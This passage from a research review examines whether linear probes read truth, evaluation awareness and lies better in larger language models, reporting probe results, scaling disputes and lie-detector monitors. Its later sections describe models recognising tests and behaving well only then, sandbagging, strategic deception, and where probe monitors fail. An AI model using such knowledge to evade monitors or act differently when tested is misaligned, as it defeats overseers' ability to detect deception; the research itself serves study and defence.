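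Transfer also improved with size. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on the two kinds of number comparison classified more than 95 percent of the Spanish translations correctly, regardless of fitting method. The fitting method mattered more in the 7B model, where mass-mean probes transferred worse than logistic regression and CCS probes.

The intervention results are less simple. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations for Spanish translation statements along directions learned from other datasets. As before, 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete change of verdict.

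| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
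| Larger and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Logistic regression directions had much stronger effects in the 70B model than in the 13B model, but mass-mean directions from city statements did not, because they already worked well at 13B. Testing only logistic regression would therefore have suggested that the 70B model relies far more on its truth direction. The number comparisons are better evidence for an effect of size, because their influence on Spanish translations grew with both methods. These results still need to be read with caution, because the direction in the last row, which was learned from nonfactual text and separates likely from unlikely endings, also changed the verdicts considerably. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

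In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. Probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, on four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The newer 8B model matched the older 13B one, which suggests that general capability matters more than parameter count.

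Bao and colleagues attribute the early failures on negation to the models rather than the probes, but a model can fail this test and still represent truth in a form that a linear probe can read. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is smaller than any of the Llama models above. A direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.079 on negated ones, but a general direction fitted to both kinds scored 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415, so by the formula above, θ_P was about 1.6 times as long as θ_G. Transfer from affirmative to negated statements therefore measures whether θ_G or θ_P is longer at the chosen layer. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found θ_G and θ_P about equally strong, so a slightly later layer might have given a better result.

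### More knowledge or easier reading

A larger model usually knows more facts, and a probe cannot read a belief that the model does not have. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the facts, that a probe classifies statements about known facts with accuracy a, and that it guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

accuracy = k·a + (1 − k)·0.5

If a small model knows 60 percent of the facts and a = 0.95, the probe's accuracy is 0.77. If a large model knows 90 percent and a is the same, the accuracy is 0.905, although the large model's known facts are no easier to read. An accuracy of 0.77 could also come from a model that knows 90 percent of the facts but whose known facts are harder to read (a = 0.80).

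The most direct remedy is to keep only the facts that every model completes correctly. Researchers can prompt each model with the facts, preferably in several wordings, drop those that any model gets wrong, and fit the probes on the rest. If the effect of size disappears, it came mostly from differences in the models' knowledge. The remaining facts will mostly be famous ones, because even the smallest model has to complete them correctly. All probes may then score close to 1, so it is better to compare their errors.

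Vicidomini defines a model's know-rate as the share of facts it completes correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a know-rate of 32 percent on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, many about obscure people, with false alternatives. A linear probe scored 0.854 on CounterFact, compared with 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model could complete. This fits the idea that probes work better on facts the model knows, but the two sets also differ in size and subject. Comparing known and unknown facts within CounterFact would be a cleaner test.

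The know-rate also seems to miss some knowledge. Suppose the probe ranked every pair correctly when it contained a known fact, and guessed only when both facts were unknown. Its AUROC would then be 1 − 0.68²/2, or 0.77, well below its actual 0.854. So the probe must be reading something about facts that the model fails to complete. Vicidomini points out that the know-rate is a lower bound, because a model may know a fact and still continue the sentence differently. The know-rate also depends on a model family's tokens and writing style, so comparisons within a family are safer than comparisons between families.

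With a larger model, a probe might need fewer labels to read known facts, or it might reach a lower error however many labels it gets. Researchers can tell these apart by fitting probes with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels and plotting the error for each model. In an invented example, the error falls from 0.20 to 0.05 on the small model and from 0.08 to 0.05 on the large one, then levels off. The large model needs fewer labels, but with enough labels the truth is equally readable in both. If the errors instead level off at 0.15 and 0.05 on facts that both models know, more labels will not close the gap, and the larger model represents truth in a form that suits a linear probe better. If the facts have not been filtered this way, a high error might only mean that the model does not know the answers.

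### Comparing the probe with the model's answers

Another control is to ask the models the same questions directly. If their answers improve with size as much as the probe's readings do, the larger models' added knowledge is enough to explain the probe's improvement. If only the probe's readings improve, something other than knowledge has changed, though not necessarily how easily a probe can read the models' beliefs.

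In *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), Liu, Casper and colleagues made this comparison for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They took each model's answer from the probabilities it assigned to the options, and trained linear probes on its last layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL, answers | GPT-2 XL, probe | GPT-J, answers | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
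| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

On SciQ, answers and probes improved by similar amounts, as expected if GPT-J simply knows more science. On CREAK, the probe was 7.5 points better with GPT-J, while the answers stayed at chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and think a better one could change the CREAK results substantially. The larger model may therefore know more here too, even though its answers don't show it.

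CREAK was the only dataset on which the probe was often confidently right when the model was confidently wrong. More often, the model was confident in a wrong answer while the probe was unsure, or each method did better on different questions. Averaging the two probabilities therefore beat the probe alone in four of six cases, and raised accuracy with GPT-J on SciQ to 90.5 percent. The comparison favours probes because they learn from many labelled examples while the model gets none. When GPT-2 XL was fine-tuned on true question-and-answer pairs, its own answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

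Later studies let models write full answers and trained probes to detect the wrong ones. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city…", the probe works best at "Hartford". On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a probe there scored 0.85 with Mistral-7B-Instruct, against 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best method based on the model's output probabilities. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap between the probe and the best such method was only 0.04.

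With Mistral, a probe scored 0.76 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These probes are therefore probably detecting, in part, how likely the model is to get a question right, which is different from whether a particular answer is true. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using ten datasets in all, the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities alone, except between tasks that need similar skills.

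Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid the problem of question difficulty by comparing answers only within a question. Their measure is

K = (correct–incorrect pairs ranked the right way round) / (all such pairs)

Gemma-2-9B was asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect answers formed eight pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer ranked higher in three pairs when answers were ranked by the probability of generating them, in five when they were ranked by the model's probability of calling them true, and in all eight when they were ranked with a linear probe.

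Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the probe's K was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best method without access to activations. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B but 14 percent for Llama-3-8B, so models of nearly the same size can differ widely. For 7.2 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1 percent. A filter that relies on the answers models generate will discard such facts.

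Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared three Qwen3 models on logic problems whose premises contain all the information needed to solve them. The models had to answer whether a conclusion follows from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and a single edit made each of the others invalid. Villuri and colleagues recorded both the answer and the margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO".

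| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer (only YES or NO allowed) | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with one fitted threshold on the margin | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

The smallest model answered "YES" every time because all its margins were positive, although they were higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. For example, if two valid conclusions had margins of 6 and 5 and two invalid ones had margins of 4 and 3, the model would answer "YES" to all four, and raising the threshold from 0 to 4.5 would make every answer correct. Fitting a single threshold raised the 0.6B model's accuracy from 50 to 81 percent, and including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

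The probe's advantage over the margin was only 0.076 in the 0.6B model and 0.008 in the 8B model. The gap seems much larger if the models are judged by their answers alone, because the small model then appears to contain a lot of information that its answers don't reflect but the large models' answers do. In this family, size mainly improved the answers and the ranking behind them, while the probe's AUROC had little room to rise. One flaw in the comparison is that the probe read the answer token in the smallest model and the last token of the prompt in the other two.

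The probe did not find information in every case. In a second task, the 0.6B model had to track an ant's position on a grid, and the false answers looked exactly like the true ones. For paths of two or three steps, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. For four to six steps, the scores fell to 0.581 and 0.538, presumably because the model could hardly work out the position.

Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, as in the studies of full answers. In this setting, ten simple features of the visible text, including its length and format, predicted correctness better than probes on the 4B model did (0.947 against 0.818), mainly because wrong answers were often fragments. Wrong trivia answers may not be so easy to spot from the text, but a size comparison based on written answers still needs to include a test of such features. Otherwise, a change in how models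 phrase their mistakes could be mistaken for a change in how well probes read their beliefs.

### A model that memorises first

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer transformer that shows why readability might follow knowledge. Its training texts consist of two facts of two tokens each, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". With probability ρ both facts are correct, and otherwise both cities are random. After "France Paris Japan", the model can therefore predict "Tokyo" with confidence, but after "France Cairo Japan" any city is equally likely. Recognising whether the first fact is true improves the prediction by up to

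H₂(ρ) = −ρ·log₂ρ − (1 − ρ)·log₂(1 − ρ)

bits, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. Real text offers some of the same incentive. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance.

To see how the model detects a false fact, write E(token) for a token's direction as an input and U(token) for the direction that makes the model predict it. These directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If we set all the learned strengths to 1, the attention step produces these contributions:

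- from "France": −E(France) + U(Paris)
- from "Paris": E(France) − U(Paris)
- from "Cairo": E(Egypt) − U(Cairo)

For "France Paris", the two contributions cancel. For "France Cairo", four perpendicular parts remain, and their sum has a squared length of 4. Attention averages over the two tokens, which halves the sum and reduces its squared length to 1. The residual stream at the city also contains the city's own input direction and a direction P for its position, each of length 1. The total squared length is therefore 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one.

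The model then normalises the activation by dividing it by its length. The entry along P, which was 1 in both cases, becomes 1/√2 = 0.71 for the true fact and 1/√3 = 0.58 for the false one, so a linear probe can read truth from this entry alone with a threshold of 0.64. Before normalisation, a linear probe fails because the activation is a sum of one part that depends on the country and one that depends on the city. As with a bag-of-words classifier, the scores for "France Paris" and "Egypt Cairo" add up to the same total as those for "France Cairo" and "Egypt Paris". Dividing by a smaller length also increases the scores for the next city, which makes the model more confident after a true fact.

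The model has to memorise the link between France and Paris before anything can cancel. In a trainable version with 512 subjects and ρ = 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the two phases in saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how accurately a linear probe classified the preceding statements as true or false.

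| Training step | Facts completed | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Knowledge and readability rose together, with no clear delay between them. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a real model's training. They found no sign that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where truth becomes readable gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore describes one possible mechanism, but probably not the main one in large models.

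A model can only check a statement against facts it recalls. With or without normalisation, a larger model's beliefs could therefore be easier to read simply because it recalls more facts, even if it is no better at comparing statements with them. The checkpoints also show that a probe's score depends on how long a model of a given size has trained.

### Wider activations and interference

Size could also help in a way that has nothing to do with knowledge. Models seem to represent more features than their activations have entries, which researchers call superposition. The directions of the features then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. If v is the truth direction, t is 1 or −1, and the other active features have strengths a_j and directions v_j, all of length 1, the reading is

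v·h = t + Σ a_j·(v·v_j)

For random directions in d dimensions, the squared overlap (v·v_j)² averages 1/d. If m other features are active, each with a random strength of 1 or −1, their interference has variance m/d. With m = 1,000, doubling the width d from 1,000 to 2,000 raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.98.

This calculation ignores the possibility that a larger model represents more features at once. If m doubles along with d, nothing is gained. It also ignores that a trained probe, such as logistic regression, can tilt its weights away from the features that interfere most. With enough labels, interference therefore affects it less than it affects a reading along v. Width also grows more slowly than parameter count. LLaMA-2-70B has ten times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-7B, but its activations are only twice as wide.

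Language models' prediction loss provides some evidence that interference matters. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) studies a toy model in which, under strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from overlaps between feature directions. In theory, this loss is proportional to 1/d, where d is the model's width. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a fit to open language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1, so doubling the width would cut this part of the loss by nearly half. The review cautions that the supporting measurements concern the model's output step and do not identify what causes the loss in the rest of the network. The measurements also do not test truth probes directly.

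In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied superposition in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features, limiting each probe to between 1 and 256 neurons from the small neural network in a layer. A feature that needs many neurons is spread out, often because it shares them with other features. In Pythia-1B, for example, several neurons respond to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases, and adding the activations of three of them singles out "social security" almost perfectly.

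On average, probes needed fewer neurons to read a feature in larger models, especially for programming languages and facts about people. But the number hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words, and some of the simplest features of the text were concentrated in fewer neurons in the smallest models. These results are only indirect evidence about linear readability, because the method measures how few neurons hold a feature, and a probe on the whole activation may read a feature just as well when it is spread across many neurons.

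Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that features split as models grow. A small model may have one feature for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate features for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capital letters in the larger model then has to combine several directions instead of using one. If truth also splits, for instance into separate directions for different subjects, a probe trained on one subject could work less well on a larger model, even if the model's wider activations reduce interference.

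## A disputed case: awareness of being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's internal belief about whether it is being tested or put to real use. It matters because a model that can recognise a safety test could behave well only during the test. Two studies used nearly the same linear probe to examine whether this belief is easier to read in larger models. The first reported that readability grows with size according to a power law. The second found no steady growth, but found that the best layer for reading the belief moves from the end of the model to its beginning.

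### A shared recipe

Both studies use the four-step method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), which examined only Llama-3.3-70B.

1. Take 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation? (A) Yes (B) No". Append each answer in turn, which gives pairs that differ only in the final letter.
2. At each layer, compute the mass-mean direction at that letter, "test" answers minus "deployment" answers, and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
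3. Run the model on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half typical of tests and half of ordinary use. Score each prompt by averaging v·h over all its tokens.
4. Compute the AUROC at every layer and report the best one.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the best direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80, well above the 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. But the test prompts scored lower than the ordinary ones, when they were supposed to score higher. A direction built from true and false factual statements also reached 0.795 on the same prompts, so a direction can score about 0.8 without having anything to do with testing.

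### Opposite trends

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the recipe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The four families were Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1. They measured the distance of the best layer's AUROC from 0.5, so that 0.3 counts the same as 0.7, and concluded that it follows a power law:

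|AUROC − 0.5| ≈ a·N^b

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are positive constants. This law can hold only over a limited range, because the left side cannot exceed 0.5. The fit is also loose. Noël (2026) reanalysed the released results in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* and found a correlation of 0.60 between size and score, so size accounts for about 36 percent of the variance.

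The layer curves usually peaked in the early-to-middle layers, and their shapes were more alike within a family than between families. Gemma-3-27B was an exception, peaking at layer 3. Chaudhary and colleagues left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its small models scored unusually high. They suspected that Qwen's training data included evaluation datasets.

Archit Manek included Qwen again in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, which covers eleven models and more sizes of Qwen. Manek gave the models the first 60 percent of a sample of test questions and found no sign that they had memorised the rest. The last column of the table shows how often each model was right when asked directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation or deployment.

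| Model | Peak AUROC | Relative depth of peak | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
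| Gemma-2-27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

Across all eleven models, the correlation between peak AUROC and the logarithm of model size is −0.55, nearly the reverse of the earlier result. Among the Qwen models, it is only −0.12.

### What a few sizes can hide

Among the 15 possible pairs of the six Qwen models, the larger model has a higher AUROC in seven and a lower AUROC in eight. Testing only the 0.5B and 3B models would show a clear rise in AUROC with size, while testing only the 3B and 7B models would show a clear fall.

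This problem could affect three of the first study's four families. The study had five sizes of Gemma 3, but only two each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, and one of GPT-OSS. (That makes ten models, so the count of 15 may include Qwen models.) Most of its evidence for a general law therefore comes from comparing families, which also differ in design and training.

Testing more model sizes reveals that the curve is uneven but doesn't explain why. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.024. The difference between Qwen's 14B and 32B models could therefore easily be chance. The drop of 0.10 from 3B to 7B is too large for that, but it could still come from the method. When Noël randomly swapped which answer in each pair counted as "test", the resulting meaningless directions had AUROCs that differed from 0.5 by an average of 0.203 or 0.220 in the 7B model, depending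 on the prompt format, compared with 0.190 for the published result. The lowest point of the Qwen curve is thus no better than a meaningless direction and is not good evidence of a real loss of evaluation awareness.

### Word content in the first layer

Manek cautiously suggests that small models pick up local cues, which become linearly readable only after much processing, while larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. The main evidence for this interpretation is the very early peaks in the two largest Qwen models, but these peaks may actually count against it.

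Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and Qwen2.5-32B has 64, so a depth of 0.021 is layer 1 in the 14B model and a depth of 0.031 is layer 2 in the 32B model. The paper counts layers from 1 and reads each activation before the layer's attention step. From these definitions, we can infer that the 14B model's peak is in the token embeddings, the initial lists h₀, and that the 32B model's peak comes after a single layer, though the paper doesn't report this.

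An embedding depends only on the token itself. Qwen brings in word order during attention, so at this point even the token's position is missing. If E(xᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th of n tokens, the prompt's score is

score = (1/n)·Σ v·E(xᵢ)

Each token contributes a fixed amount to the score, as in a bag-of-words classifier. Shuffling the prompt's tokens would leave the score unchanged, so the score cannot measure an abstract property of the whole prompt.

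The direction v also loses its meaning at this layer. Before any layer has run, the activation at the answer is just the embedding of "A" or "B", whatever the question was. Suppose that "A" is the "test" answer in a share q of the pairs. The difference between the averages is then

[q·E(A) + (1 − q)·E(B)] − [(1 − q)·E(A) + q·E(B)] = (2q − 1)·(E(A) − E(B))

If q is exactly one half, the vector is zero. Otherwise, scaling it to length 1 removes the factor 2q − 1 except for its sign, so v is the direction between the embeddings of "A" and "B". The AUROC of 0.754 would then mean that the words in test prompts and ordinary prompts differ in how close their embeddings are to those of "A" or "B".

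The two kinds of prompt look very different, so many unrelated directions will separate them to some extent. The test prompts in SAD are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the ordinary ones are real user requests. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier on them and obtained an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" indicated a test, while words such as "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use.

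The layer numbers are open to doubt. The reported depth of 0.560 for Qwen2.5-7B matches none of its 28 layers, since 15/28 is 0.536 and 16/28 is 0.571. If the layers were counted from zero, the two early peaks would come after one and two layers, and attention could have combined some words by then. Those layers would still be an odd place to look for the more abstract representation, because truth directions seem to become more general over many layers.

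### How firmly the peak is located

Even without the problem in the embeddings, the late-to-early shift depends on which layer scores highest, and small changes in the data can move that layer when scores are similar across layers. Noël resampled the test prompts and found that the best layer moved across 26 percent of the layers in the median case, and up to 83 percent. The best depth may shift with model size, but comparing a single best layer per model is not enough to show that it does.

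Some peaks replicate. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used the same method on 35 models and found a median best depth of 0.46. Their result for Llama-3.2-1B, an AUROC of 0.860 at layer 6 of 16, is close to Manek's.

But changing only the instructions can move the best layer within the same model. *Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, a personal replication on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, tested a system prompt that tells the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment. Nguyen and colleagues had used this prompt only when building the direction, while Chaudhary and colleagues had also used it when scoring the test prompts. Adding the prompt when building the direction lowered the AUROC for Gemma-3-1B. For Gemma-3-4B, it raised the AUROC considerably and moved the best layer from the first to a late one, a shift about as large as the one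 Manek attributes to model size.

Chaudhary and colleagues also found the early peak in Qwen2.5-32B at layer 2. This consistency would be expected if the peak comes from the vocabulary of the prompts, which was the same in both studies.

### Choices that can create a trend

The recipe builds v at one answer letter but applies it to every token of a different kind of text. The "test" direction may not be the same in both places, so Manek interprets AUROC only as a measure of separation, without regard to sign. Ignoring the sign makes chance results look better, because a direction that ranks the prompts backwards also counts as a success. Choosing the best layer inflates them further. For example, if a meaningless direction had an AUROC of 0.42 at one layer and 0.61 at another, the reported distance from 0.5 would be 0.11 instead of 0.

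The right baseline is therefore the score a meaningless direction gets under the same rules. For the four smaller Qwen models, Noël found that this baseline was 70 to 116 percent of Manek's published scores. The power-law study's correlation with model size fell slightly, from 0.600 to 0.561, under a weaker test that corrects only for picking the best layer. Applying the stricter test to that study would require running all 15 models, which nobody has done.

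The wording used to build the direction may matter most. Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment, and placed the same tasks under each. The 36 combinations gave 36 directions, which Noël scored on Qwen models from 0.5B to 7B. The correlation between score and size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. With one description of an evaluation, a trial monitored by an oversight team, the result depended on the contrast:

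| Description of deployment | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | 0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

The scores are distances from 0.5. The trends were reproducible, although correlations over four models are usually fragile. When Noël computed the trends on separate halves of the test prompts, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, so each wording has its own trend with size. Qwen3 and OLMo-2 also had both positive and negative trends, but 67 and 83 percent were positive, respectively. This leans towards the power-law study's conclusion but doesn't support a specific law.

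These experiments do not prove that wording caused the original disagreement. Noël built directions from whole prompts rather than pairs of answer letters, and the two original studies tested different generations of Gemma and Llama. The disagreement may also come from a simpler error, since two of the released score files swap the layer and test-prompt axes relative to the other files. The sign of a published trend depends on which order is correct.

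### Asking the models

The models' own classifications are also inconclusive. In Manek's table, the three larger Qwen models answer more accurately than the three smaller ones, but Gemma's accuracy falls from 0.770 to 0.507 as size increases. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models have the highest probe scores in their family but answer at chance. As with the logic problems above, a model could rank the examples well and still answer at chance if its threshold is badly placed. Manek also used only one prompt, and Llama-3.2-1B gave a usable answer to only 60 percent of the questions.

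Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models to classify chat transcripts and measured their performance by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for every tenfold increase in model size, while instruction tuning added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Across models, AUROC was barely correlated with the probe's score (rank correlation −0.11), so the two methods do not seem to measure the same trait.

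The models' answers also depend on format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, the best model scored 0.622, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 because it had been treating nearly everything that looked like a benchmark as a test.

### An experiment that could decide it

A better experiment would start by separating a prompt's format from its purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows that this can be done. A standard probe labelled 94.5 percent of ordinary requests as evaluations once they were rewritten in a benchmark's format. Training on pairs that break the link between format and purpose cut that share to 7.2 percent, and the new probe still recognised all the evaluation prompts written in a casual style.

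To test the claims about size and depth, researchers could go further and use the same words in both classes. For example, "The users have left and the graders are reading" describes a test, and "The graders have left and the users are reading" describes ordinary use. In the embeddings, the two sentences have identical average scores, so the AUROC must be exactly 0.5 there. The rest of the design follows from the faults above:

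- Test at least six sizes in each of several families.
- Use about ten wordings and report the trend for each one. Noël estimates that nine would be enough to rank models reliably if they differ as much as the published scores suggest.
- Build and score the direction at the same token, and fix its sign in advance.
- Report the range of near-best layers in each model.
- Compare the result with directions built from shuffled labels.

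If larger models encode the distinction more abstractly, probes should first be able to read it at a smaller relative depth in those models, and for most wordings. If the early peaks came from vocabulary, they should disappear. If the trend with size still changes sign from one wording to the next, "evaluation awareness" covers too much for a single power law to describe.

Such a probe would still show only that a model represents what the prompt implies about testing, not that it believes it is being tested. Model organisms can help because their training supplies a known behaviour to predict, but results so far are mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well probes predict when the model will produce a certain marker. Directions from simple contrasts, like those in the scaling studies, had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four benchmarks,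 and the best trained probe reached 0.661. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used models trained to write Python type hints more often when a task looks like an evaluation. Probes trained without coding tasks had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.71 on coding tasks. Training the same behaviour into every size of one model family would show whether probe scores rise with size because larger models recognise tests more often or because the same recognition becomes easier to read.

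## Checking whether the trend holds for new data and for trained lying

Probes usually work better on larger models when the test data resemble the training data. A lie detector must also work on lies that differ from its training examples, including lies that nobody told the model to tell. Researchers mostly define a lie as a statement the model makes while believing it to be false, so detecting one requires reading a belief that the output contradicts.

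Linear probes detect familiar kinds of lies more accurately in larger models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in Llama and Qwen models. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70 to 80 percent accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90 percent on versions that reason before answering.

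Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 405 billion parameters in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They used DolusChat, a dataset with one truthful and one deceptive response to each query. While training the models, they used a linear probe on the middle layer to flag suspicious responses. With a threshold that caught 99 percent of the deceptive responses in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34 percent for the 1B Llama model to 14 percent for the 405B one. This rate depends on how each model responded to the training as well as on how well the probe could read it. The conversations in DolusChat also always contain enough information to reveal the lie, so a monitor that reads only the text could catch it too.

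### New kinds of lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the safety lab Apollo Research trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. They then applied this "Apollo probe" to longer responses, including role-play, lies about insider trading, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Many later experiments build on this work, and Natarajan and colleagues varied the instruction-pair method.

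A 2026 forum study ran the 70B model's responses through three Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It trained a new probe on each of the three datasets and tested each probe on the other two. The table gives AUROCs for the Llama probes trained on role-play.

| Model | New role-play responses | Sandbagging responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.863 | 0.205 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.908 | 0.221 |
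| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.936 | 0.157 |

Across all five models, the average score was 0.468 over the 30 tests that used a different dataset from the training one. Scores on role-play rise with model size, but on sandbagging the largest model has the most strongly reversed ranking. With the 8B model, the probe rated the sandbagged answer as more honest than the honest one in 84 percent of pairs. Reversing the probe would fix this, but nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples of the new lies.

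In this study, the small models only read the text, so they were not lying, and they may not have known the right answers. The format probably also revealed some of the labels, since probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored at least 0.99 even with the 1B model. The choice of tokens also mattered. In a follow-up on Llama-3.2-3B, averaging over the whole response gave 0.221, while averaging over its last four tokens gave 0.577.

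None of this contradicts the results on the 70B model, where the probe had different training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that model size may explain why the best of its five probes scored only 0.706 on the role-play responses, compared with 0.964 for the Apollo probe on Llama-3.3-70B. But the kind of lie mattered at least as much. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a dataset where, as in their training data, the honest and deceptive answers were identical and only the system prompt differed.

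The problem also occurs in large models. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used Liars' Bench, which contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In its hardest dataset, models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although they have been shown to know them. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B, applied at layer 20 of 80, scored 0.12 on this dataset. A similar probe on the middle layer ranked the responses well but flagged no lies at the benchmark's threshold.

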